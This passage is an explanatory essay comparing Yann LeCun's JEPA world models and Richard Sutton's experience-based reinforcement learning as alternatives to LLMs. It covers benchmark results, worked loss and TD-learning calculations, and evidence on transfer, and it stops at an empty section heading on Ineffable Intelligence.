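Yann LeCun thinks a system that learned mainly from text has no working model of the physical world, so it cannot foresee the results of an action. He considers this a more basic problem with LLMs than their lack of a way to keep learning after release. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He wants to train world models on video instead.

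鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, reports two flaws in LLMs that LeCun considers beyond repair. He says an LLM can describe what might follow from an action, but only by reproducing patterns from its training text, without simulating anything. It also compares plans by how much they sound like good plans, rather than by their predicted results. The article says that many LLMs, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, recommend walking because it is so close, and overlook that the car has to get there too.

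One wrong answer cannot show whether a model doesn't understand cause and effect or just failed to apply that understanding. GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the general form of the claim, because the programs it wrote for the maze with patrols amounted to a predictive model that it used to plan. However, a grid with fixed rules is far simpler than a kitchen. LeCun regards such tools as external additions that don't change how the LLM itself learns.

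### A four-year-old's hundred terabytes

LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the publicly available text online, and each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain.

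text, low estimate: 20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

text, high estimate: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes, so by the age of four a child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs take in from text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

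The multiplication is right, but bytes measure storage, and a byte of video usually carries much less information than a byte of text. A child who watches a motionless room for a minute receives 120 million bytes, nearly all of them repeating the first second. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" takes 24 bytes and sums up a great many minutes of watching. But the sentence is useful only to someone who already knows what objects and falling are, and LeCun argues that people learn this from experience.

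Images can be very redundant. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a small world model that LeCun helped to build, reduces each image from 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) to 192 numbers, and a separate network can redraw the scene from those. The scenes are very simple simulations, so real video would not shrink nearly as far. LeCun could also reply that redundancy makes learning by prediction possible, because nobody can predict the next frame of a video if each frame is unrelated to the last.

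LeCun's own research offers a better test of whether the amount of visual data is what matters. V-JEPA 2, a model he and his colleagues built at Meta, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. That is over 60 times as long as the four-year-old has been awake, yet the model has far less general ability than a four-year-old. Increasing the training set from 2 million videos to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 percentage point (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*).

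A child also moves around, handles things and chooses where to look, which a model can't do from a collection of videos. But that difference is about acting in the world, and the calculation includes only visual input. People blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes and still develop ordinary human intelligence, with the help of touch, hearing and conversation.

LeCun's conclusion is also only about text, and leading LLMs now train on images too. His comparison is more convincing as a point about efficiency, since a four-year-old talks fluently after hearing a tiny fraction of the words in an LLM's training text. This is a good reason to look for a better way of learning, but it doesn't show that the better way has to come from vision.

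### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun's proposed way of learning is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a version that plans actions, training works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the current image into a short list of numbers, the encoding z.
2. A predictor network takes z and an action, and outputs its guess ẑ′ at the encoding of the next image.
3. The encoder turns the actual next image into its encoding z′.
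4. Training adjusts both networks to make ẑ′ closer to z′.

The prediction loss is the squared distance between the two encodings:

prediction loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

Suppose each encoding has only two numbers. If the predictor outputs (0.8, 0.3) and the next image's encoding is (0.9, 0.1), the loss is (−0.1)² + 0.2² = 0.05, calculated from the encodings without comparing any pixels.

LeCun explains the advantage with an open bottle full of water. Someone who pushes it knows that it may fall over, but can't say in which direction, let alone how the light will move across its surface. Training on pixels penalises a model for every detail it gets wrong, so the model spends much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict. A JEPA can leave them out of the encoding. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The survey is more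 favourable to the approach than JEPAs' thin record in planning yet justifies.

Maes and colleagues tested part of this claim. When they trained their model to redraw each image as well as predict encodings, its success rate on a simulated pushing task fell from 96% to 86%. The result varied a good deal between training runs and comes from one simple task, but it is what we would expect if LeCun's argument is right.

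Other developers still build world models that generate images. *Atlas* (2026), from Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, presents a model that generates pictures, videos and three-dimensional scenes. World Labs pretrained it on text, images, video and 3D data together, so success for "world models" would not necessarily mean success for JEPA, or even for a design without text.

### The problem of collapse

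The prediction loss can be zero even when the model has learned nothing. If the encoder gives every image the encoding (0, 0), the predictor can always predict (0, 0) and be correct. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it. The drawbacks listed in the table come from Maes and colleagues.

| Model | How it prevents collapse | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | A slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the targets, and the loss does not adjust that copy directly | Theorists do not fully understand why it works |
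| DINO-WM | The encoder comes ready-trained from a large image collection and stays fixed | The model can use only what that encoder captures |
| PLDM | The loss has six extra terms, some of which reward varied encodings | Training is unstable, and the terms are hard to balance |
| LeWorldModel | One extra term, SIGReg, makes the encodings spread out in a standard shape | It seems to work poorly on very simple scenes |

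SIGReg pushes the encodings towards a cloud that has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions and measures how far the encodings depart from a bell curve along each. If the encoder has collapsed, all the encodings sit at a single point, which looks nothing like a bell curve, and the penalty is large. The full loss for LeWorldModel is:

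loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(all encodings in the batch)

The setting of 0.1 is the only one that needs much tuning. PLDM has six such settings, so trying every combination of ten values for each would take a million training runs.

### Planning by search

Once the model can predict, it can plan without any further training. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a goal encoding. The planner then looks for the actions whose predicted result lies closest to it:

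cost of a plan = ‖predicted final encoding − goal encoding‖²

LeWorldModel's planner starts with 300 random sequences of actions. The predictor predicts where each would lead, and the planner keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. It then draws 300 new sequences that resemble those 30, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds on the hardest search. The robot or simulated agent carries out the resulting plan, observes the new situation and plans again. Some reinforcement learning agents also plan with learned models, but they learn from rewards, whereas a JEPA needs only recordings of what happened after each action.

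Long plans are difficult because the model feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next, so small errors add up. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) avoids some of this error by predicting the result of the first two, three or more actions directly from the current image. This raised average success on four tasks from 85.8% to 90.5% and cut planning time by about half, but each plan still covers only a short stretch of activity.

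### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, they hid patches of each video clip and trained the model to predict the encodings of the hidden parts. This stage used no text and no information about actions. They then froze the encoder, which has about a billion weights, and trained a new predictor of 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot video and records of how the arm moved. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or for success.

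They tested the result on the same type of arm, in two laboratories and with objects that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot policy that outputs actions directly instead of searching for a plan. Each figure below covers 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with action predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
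| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is real transfer to new rooms and objects, from very little robot data. But with only 20 trials, a measured 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The arm also has to grasp the box before it can place it, yet it succeeded at placing the box far more often than at grasping it in a separate test. The two tests used different goal images, which suggests that success depends heavily on how people set up the task.

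People also did much of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the model three images to work towards in turn: the object in the gripper for four steps, the object near its destination for ten, and the finished result for four. Each action took 16 seconds to compute, so the whole task required nearly five minutes of computation. Assran and colleagues say the model cannot yet do such tasks without intermediate images, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

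The model was also sensitive to camera position. It has to work out from the picture which way the arm will move, often without seeing the robot's base. The researchers tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked for all the experiments.

The V-JEPA 2 paper also compares the model with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. Because generating video is so slow, it considered only a tenth as many plans per round as V-JEPA 2. The comparison is therefore better evidence that V-JEPA 2 is faster, which is an advantage in a planner, than that it understands the scene better.

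### Behind LeWorldModel's 96%

Press reports on LeWorldModel usually mention two figures from the paper, the model's 15 million weights and its 96% success rate on a task called Push-T. In this task, a dot on a flat screen pushes a T-shaped block into position. Maes and colleagues trained the model three times, tested it on 50 cases each time, and found an average success rate of 96.0%, with a spread of 2.83 points.

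The test cases came from the same collection of recordings the model trained on. The researchers picked a moment in a recording as the start and the situation 25 time steps later as the goal, then gave the model 50 steps to get there. Every goal was therefore close by and known to be reachable. The training set for Push-T contained 20,000 expert demonstrations, so the test measures short-range control in a familiar setting.

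Gao and Xu list the success rates on all four of the simulated tasks:

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: move a dot through a door | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Reacher: position a two-jointed arm | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| Push-T: push a block | 96% | 74% | 78% |
| Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | 74% | 86% | 65% |

LeWorldModel came last on the easiest task, perhaps because SIGReg forces the encodings of a very simple scene to spread over many more dimensions than the scene has. Its lead on Push-T depends on which DINO-WM result it is compared with. Maes and colleagues give DINO-WM 92% in another table, probably because it also received the dot's position as numbers there.

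DINO-WM did best on the cube task, the most visually complex of the four. Its encoder had trained on about 124 million ordinary images and none from these simulations, so general visual experience evidently carried over to a new setting. That is encouraging for learning from large collections of video, though it is evidence for pretraining in general more than for JEPA.

The researchers also tested what LeWorldModel had learned about physics. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments. It rose much less when an object changed colour. The model's predictions evidently depend on position and very little on colour, which suits the tasks. Neither LeWorldModel nor the two rival models captured much about which way the cube was facing.

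### Did anything transfer beyond physical control?

Maes and colleagues trained a separate copy of LeWorldModel for each task, so their results don't measure transfer between tasks. They could easily measure it by training one copy on Push-T and then on the cube task, training another on the cube task alone, and comparing how many cube-task recordings each needs to reach 70% success. If the first copy needed far fewer, that would show that Push-T had taught it something general about objects and pushing.

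V-JEPA 2 has been tested on a wider range of tasks. To test recognition, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a small network on labelled examples to read the answer from its encodings. On a test of distinguishing similar hand movements, it reached 77.3%, compared with 69.7% for the best rival tested in the same way. Another test used video of someone cooking and allowed the model five guesses at what the person would do one second later. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, while the best earlier system, built on an LLM with about eight billion weights, scored 27.6. A version of V-JEPA 2 with only 300 million weights also outscored that system.

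These results support LeCun's claim that learning from video gives a better grasp of movement than adding vision to an LLM, at least compared with the LLMs of 2024. But the coverage of the training data is as much of a problem here as it is for LLMs, because the model had seen a great deal of material similar to the tests. The researchers chose part of the pretraining video for its similarity to the training sets of several of these tests, including the cooking one, though they excluded the test videos. The model's accuracy also dropped when it had to predict more than a second ahead.

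V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about videos only when it is connected to an LLM, which it needs to understand the questions. The combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, the best result at the time for systems with about eight billion weights. The video encoder was trained without any text, so what it learned from video was clearly useful to a language model.

None of these experiments tested a JEPA on mathematics, programming, law or anything else that people do mainly with symbols, so they provide no evidence for or against far transfer. They don't show autonomous skill acquisition either. Both models learned from recordings that other people or programs had made, and their weights stay fixed while they plan, just as an LLM's do in use. A planner can reach a goal it has never been given before, which is valuable, but the model doesn't improve with repeated attempts.

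LeCun doesn't expect world models to take over the symbolic work. According to 鉅亨網, he envisages a three-layer system. An LLM handles language, recalls knowledge, and does code, mathematics and paperwork directly. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, and a third layer chooses actions that meet the system's goals without breaking its safety limits. If AGI came from this design, removing the LLM would also remove much of its general ability. It would arguably be an LLM system with a world model attached, which would put LeCun much closer to his opponents' position than his public statements suggest.

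### Robot policies built on language models

The main rival to JEPA in robotics is the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Developers usually start with an LLM that has also learned from images, then train it on demonstrations to output movements in response to a camera image and an instruction. If the model can handle objects that weren't in the demonstrations, knowledge from text and images has transferred to physical action, which would be direct evidence against LeCun's view.

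He says that VLAs have basically "failed". He complains that they learn by imitation, so each new task, setting or object tends to require new, expensive demonstrations. 鉅亨網 contrasts this with language skills learned from web text, which carry over to many other tasks. It thus credits LLMs with more transfer than many of their critics do. The site also cites VLATest, a 2025 study of seven VLAs, in which changing the lighting or camera angle greatly reduced success. Other studies found that some VLAs largely ignored the instruction and relied on visual input.

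V-JEPA 2 also needed a carefully chosen camera position, so both approaches share this weakness. The reason may be that both learn from little robot data, with little variety.

In the comparison with V-JEPA 2, Octo grasped the cup in only three of 20 trials, despite having trained on over a million robot recordings. This supports LeCun less than it seems to. Octo learned mostly from robot data and doesn't contain a large vision-language model, so its failure can't show that knowledge from text and images fails to transfer. Assran and colleagues also gave it goal images instead of instructions, which left its language ability unused.

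More recent policies contain such models, and their developers report better transfer. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its policy π0.5 had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Google DeepMind reported later that year that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks on one robot that it had learned only on a robot with a different body. The developers tested their own products, and the tasks were familiar household and tabletop jobs. The results are still hard to reconcile with "failed", because an imitator should have trouble with new rooms and new bodies.

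Nobody can rank the approaches from these results because the robots, tasks and amounts of data all differ. To rank them, researchers would need to train a VLA and a JEPA planner on the same demonstrations, then test both in the same unfamiliar rooms with the same objects. Including a third system, with the VLA's design but no pretraining on text, would show how much the language model contributes.

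### What has AMI Labs published?

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* observed at the time that AMI Labs had no product or research results. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would begin with fundamental research and people should not expect a product within three months.

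The best-known results in this line of work come from outside AMI. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's, though several of its developers, including Michael Rabbat, have since joined AMI. The LeWorldModel paper lists LeCun under New York University. Shortly before AMI's launch, he and some of its future engineers published VL-JEPA, a model for images and language with 1.6 billion weights. LeMagIT reports that it roughly matched the best two-billion-weight models on visual understanding, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, so the gain was more in efficiency than in ability.

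On its website, AMI Labs promises open publications and open-source code, and says it believes that real intelligence starts in the world, not in language. In July 2026, LeCun was still making the general case for this view at a conference in Paris (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Two months later Rabbat, now AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" but declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

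A newsletter that follows AMI describes several new papers on JEPA that appeared in October, but does not make clear how much of the work is the company's own (French Tech Journal, 2026). One paper presents a hierarchical JEPA, with code. In a hierarchical design, an upper level plans in long, coarse steps and passes intermediate goals to a lower level. If this works on real robots, the system could set its own intermediate goals, which people had to supply to V-JEPA 2 as images.

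Another project, RoboJEPA, enlarged the predictor to eight billion weights and trained it on several kinds of robot body. Its developers claim that planning improves predictably with more computing power. This may be the most important of the new results, because LLM developers relied on the same kind of regularity when they decided to build much larger models. It would matter more for AGI if the larger models also needed fewer recordings to learn a new kind of task. LeCun expects the need for a new paradigm to be obvious to everyone by early 2027, but says the solution may not exist by then.

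## Would agents that learn from their own experience do better?

Rich Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wants to build agents that, unlike V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, would learn by trying things for themselves. These agents would act, observe what happens and adjust their weights for as long as they ran.

### Sutton's objection to LLMs

Sutton explained his objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He says an LLM learns from examples of what people did in particular situations, so it learns to do what a person would do. A system that imitates people's words need not have the model of the world that people have.

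He also says that an LLM has no goal in the world, so it has no way to find out whether it was right. In RL, a good action is one that leads to reward, so an agent can test its predictions about which actions are good. An LLM in conversation has no such test, and its weights don't change when the user's reply is unexpected.

Patel replied that a model already predicts what comes next when it predicts the next token, and that training corrects its mistakes. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response. This overlooks training text that records responses. A transcript contains the reply as well as the question, and a laboratory report contains the result as well as the procedure, so pretraining does reward a model for predicting consequences. However, these are consequences of other people's actions, and the model cannot run its own experiments to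 settle a doubt. Sutton's point about fixed weights is stronger than his point about next-token prediction.

Sutton's complaint about goals applies less well to models with further RL training. When Patel mentioned the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world by acting there.

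They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought children begin by imitating adults. Sutton said that no one shows an infant how to move its eyes or which muscles to use to make a sound. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He offered little evidence for that estimate, and squirrels lack the abilities in dispute, such as mathematics and law.

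### His remarks on transfer

When Patel asked whether RL had ever produced the transfer that a general agent would need, Sutton replied, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," meaning anywhere in deep learning. In his view, when a design generalises well, the credit belongs to the researchers, who tried different designs until they found one that did. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error, finds a solution to the problems in the training data. He says that nothing in the method favours a solution that will also work on new problems.

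That is too strong, because gradient descent is biased toward some solutions over others. The two-weight network used earlier to illustrate forgetting had to output 2 when both inputs were 1. Weights of 5 and −3 would have worked as well as 1 and 1, but gradient descent starting from zero always arrives at 1 and 1, because it changes both weights equally. Sutton could fairly reply that this bias is only sometimes a good one, since the next task in that example needed weights of 3 and −1.

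Sutton also thinks LLMs are poor evidence about generalisation because nobody knows what they have already read, which is the problem of coverage again. But his criticism of gradient descent, if it is right, applies to RL agents too, since nearly all the successful ones use it. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". He wants learning algorithms that neither LLMs nor today's RL agents have, so his remarks give no reason to expect that those agents transfer learning better than LLMs do.

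### The "era of experience"

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton argue that the human text most useful for improving a strong model is nearly used up, and that it doesn't contain new theorems and technologies anyway. In their view, an agent that generates its own data by acting will not run out of data, and that data will get harder as the agent gets better.

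Silver and Sutton want agents to have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of short conversations, and to be rewarded according to the consequences of their actions. Someone who bakes a cake and reports that it tasted good is supplying what they call a grounded reward, whereas someone who approves of the recipe after only reading it is judging in advance. If a user asks an agent to improve her fitness, the agent could build a reward from her heart rate, sleep and steps, then revise it if she is dissatisfied.

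The best argument in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" for grounding an agent's reasoning in the real world comes from history. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from the first explanation to the second by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. An agent that only reasons over inherited text could repeat the mistakes in that text indefinitely.

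The paper criticizes LLMs less harshly than Sutton does in interviews. Its main example of the new era is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Google DeepMind built it around a pretrained language model. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton define RL broadly enough to include an agent that adapts "in-context", with no change to its weights. By that definition, GPT-6 Astra was learning from experience when it worked out the games in ARC-AGI-3.

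### How such an agent learns

At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Sutton divides the agent into four parts. Perception turns observations into a summary of the current situation, called the state. The policy chooses actions. The value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The last part is a world model, which Sutton calls the transition model.

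Most rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess program learns only at the end whether it has won, perhaps 40 moves after the one that mattered. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, deals with the delay by comparing two successive estimates:

TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + α × TD error

V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent was in, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it moved to. The reward it received during the move is r. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

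Suppose a chess agent puts its chance of winning at 0.50. It captures a knight, and after its opponent's reply it puts the chance at 0.70. The game is not over, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1:

TD error = 0 + 1 × 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

new V(s) = 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.52

Without waiting for the result, the agent rates the earlier position slightly higher and uses the same error of 0.20 to make the capture more likely next time. If the 0.70 was too high, later errors will be negative and bring it down. Sutton gives the same account of someone who spends ten years building a company. Each sign of progress raises the founder's estimate of success, and that rise rewards the step that produced it.

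Patel doubted that a reward signal could carry enough information to learn a whole job from. Sutton agreed that reward is only a small part of the information. The agent learns its transition model from everything it observes, since each observation shows whether the last prediction was right.

With a transition model, the agent can plan by simulating actions before taking them. Suppose the model predicts that one move has an 80% chance of leading to a position worth 0.70 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth 0.20. The move is worth 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, so the agent prefers it to a safe move worth 0.55. The agent can also learn from simulated steps by applying the TD update to them.

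MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that Silver helped create, learned a model and planned with it in Go, chess and video games. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field had yet made a system do this, but Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself. MuZero's model looks ahead one move at a time, and it would be hopeless to plan a journey between cities that way, by individual muscle movements.

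### OaK, step by step

Sutton's proposal for discovering such abstractions is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), gives the order in which the agent builds each abstraction. The invented example here is a robot that earns reward for delivering parcels in an office.

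1. The agent constructs a feature, a quantity that describes some aspect of its situation. The robot might develop one that is high when a door in front of it is open.
2. It sets itself a subtask, which is to make that feature high.
3. It learns an option that does this. The robot learns to approach a door, turn the handle and stop once the door is open.
4. It learns a model of the option. Opening a door takes about 20 seconds, uses a little power and usually leaves the robot in the doorway.
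5. It plans with that model. The robot can now consider "open the door, then cross the corridor" without simulating each turn of its motors.

The robot can then build new features from old ones and repeat the process at a higher level. OaK would also offer a way to transfer learning between tasks, because an option for opening doors is useful in cleaning and rescue work as well as in delivering parcels. The Tech (2026) reports that Sutton said in a lecture at MIT that the agent has to do all this while it runs because the world is too complicated for designers to supply the right abstractions in advance.

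Sutton and colleagues tried the last four steps in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using an agent that moved around simulated grids of two and four rooms. In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent gets a bonus for reaching the feature but still counts the ordinary rewards and penalties on the way, so it does not learn to reach a doorway by a route with heavy penalties. These subtasks led to more useful options than the alternative subtasks did.

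In their 2022 work, the researchers ran the steps one after another, whereas OaK requires them to run at once and influence each other. They called subtasks based on features the least proven of their ideas. They also said that methods of search control, which determine what an agent considers when it plans, had yet to be invented. An agent with thousands of options needs such a method because it cannot consider every combination. The agent should also keep the features that prove useful in planning and discard the rest, but the researchers left this for later work.

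In a 2025 talk that galtay summarises, Sutton divided OaK into eight processes and labelled the progress on each, from "Seems done" to "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Some processes needed reliable continual deep learning, which was not yet available, and another seemed easy but could not be done until the rest were. OaK is therefore a research plan with some working parts, and nobody has tested a complete OaK agent.

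### Networks that stop learning

Continual deep learning is difficult partly because of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn after long training. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, through thousands of pairs. They tested it on each pair immediately after training, so forgetting could not affect the score. In an early version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear network. A simulated four-legged robot trained by RL also lost plasticity when the researchers kept changing how slippery the ground was.

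A network starts with random weights, whose variety gives training many possible features to develop. Long training uses up this variety, and many units stop responding at all. The researchers kept networks learning with continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones.

Follow-up work has dealt with a related weakness, which is that most RL programs store their experience and train on it repeatedly. An agent learning in real time with little memory cannot do this. In late 2024, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood reported in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* that agents could learn from each observation once, discard it, and still do about as well on standard simulated tasks as agents that stored their data.

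None of this cures catastrophic forgetting, though Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it is "totally curable". His cure gives each weight its own step size, which the network also learns, and adds new units. The two-weight network shows why he needs both. Training on task B ruined task A by changing w₁. A tiny step size for w₁ would have protected task A, but the network would then have barely learned task B. Suppose it also acquired a new unit that outputs 1 during task B and 0 during task A. Training could raise that unit's weight to 2 and leave the others alone:

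task A: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

task B: 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

Both answers are now right. In a large network, the hard part is finding a unit that separates the old situations from the new ones, and randomly proposed units may rarely do so. Sutton and Javed hope to combine the two methods over the next couple of years. They founded Oak Lab in 2026 for this work. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that they eventually want an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

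### Do RL agents transfer what they learn?

AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, shogi and Go to a superhuman level, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. MuZero worked the same way. Patel relayed a question from the philosopher Toby Ord about whether RL provides so little information that a system can learn only one thing at a time. Sutton answered that DeepMind had simply not tried to build one agent for all the games.

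DeepMind had tried something close to this with another system, IMPALA, which Lasse Espeholt and colleagues described in 2018. They trained one network on 30 tasks in similar three-dimensional worlds and found positive transfer between the tasks. They trained another on 57 Atari games, which have much less in common. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, that network's median score was about 60%, while networks trained on one game each reached about 192%. So RL can teach one network many things, but the benefit of sharing disappeared when the tasks were less alike. The shared network may also have been too small for 57 games.

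Agents often failed to generalise even within a game. In 2019, OpenAI published tests of RL agents on games that generate new levels automatically. Some agents had to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. In 2023, DeepMind used RL to train an agent called AdA on a far wider range of tasks in a simulated world. AdA could work out an unfamiliar task within a few attempts, about as fast as people. It contained no language model, but it adapted the way an LLM does, since its weights were fixed during the test and it used a transformer to draw on its recent experience. The new tasks also shared the physics and objects of the training tasks, so this was near transfer.

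Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns a world model and practises inside it. Using the same settings for every task, it learned more than 150 tasks, including finding diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. The method is very general, but each task needed its own training run from scratch, so the results gave no evidence that learning transfers from one task to another.

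A small network with no language model won the ARC-AGI-3 preview contest in the summer of 2025. Within each game, it learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen. It scored 12.58% on games it had never seen, well ahead of the LLM agents of the time. This was a success for learning from experience, but the network began each game knowing almost nothing and had no earlier skill to transfer. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on the finished test, but the two scores are not comparable because ARC Prize changed the games and the scoring.

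### Agents that start from people

More recent game agents do carry skills to new games, but they learned those skills largely from people. Nvidia trained NitroGen on 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games, then trained it a little on a new game. It succeeded up to 52% more often than the same network trained on that game from scratch. This is a proper test of transfer because it compares performance with and without the earlier learning, and NitroGen contains no LLM. But NitroGen learned by imitation, which Sutton considers the wrong foundation.

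Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind reported that it followed instructions better than its predecessor in two games it had not been trained on, a Viking survival game and a research version of Minecraft. It also improved at a new game through practice, without further human demonstrations.

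SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's LLM, which gives the agent its understanding of instructions and much of its general knowledge. During practice, a Gemini model also sets the tasks and estimates the reward. SIMA 2 counts as an LLM system because little of that general ability would remain without the LLM. When it practices, the agent comes close to acquiring skills on its own, which suggests that learning from experience and pretraining on text can work together. The developers tested the agent themselves. Nobody has run an otherwise identical agent without the language model, so the size of the LLM's contribution is unknown.

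### Is text the cheapest place to start?

Patel's main objection was that learning from experience could start with an LLM, which developers already train further by RL. He argued that pretraining lets a model get some answers right from the beginning, which gives RL something to reinforce.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with ten possible actions, only one of which is right, and the agent gets a reward only if it completes the task. An agent that acts at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward and learns nothing. A pretrained model that chooses correctly 90% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%). An agent with curiosity or good intermediate rewards would do far better than random, but someone has to design those or find a way for the agent to learn them.

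Sutton accepts that starting from human knowledge need not do harm, but says that in practice it always has. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He suggests that researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in, and others overtake them. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and AlphaZero, which used none, surpassed it.

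AlphaZero had two advantages that few real tasks offer. It played against itself, so even when it moved at random, one side usually won and it always had something to learn from. It also had a perfect simulator. It took about 44 million games to learn chess. That many real-world attempts, at one minute each, would take 84 years, or a month with a thousand robots that shared what they learned. But some attempts take much longer, and Silver and Sutton themselves point out that drug trials cannot be completed overnight.

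Sutton and Javed have little objection to pretraining. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much of it as they like, and that the big disagreement is over whether to let the model learn afterwards. He doubts that anyone could add his and Sutton's algorithms to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the start, but he sees no obstacle to training a new foundation model with them. If that model learned mainly by predicting text, it would still be an LLM, but it would keep learning after pretraining.

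*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong page about the interview, includes the reply that the system around an LLM can learn continually even if the LLM does not, so Sutton's case against fixed weights does not rule out LLM systems. For tasks that people have written about a lot, text looks like a much more efficient start than random exploration. The advantage should be smaller for skills like balancing a robot, which text barely describes and an agent can practice in a simulator.

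### What Ineffable Intelligence has disclosed

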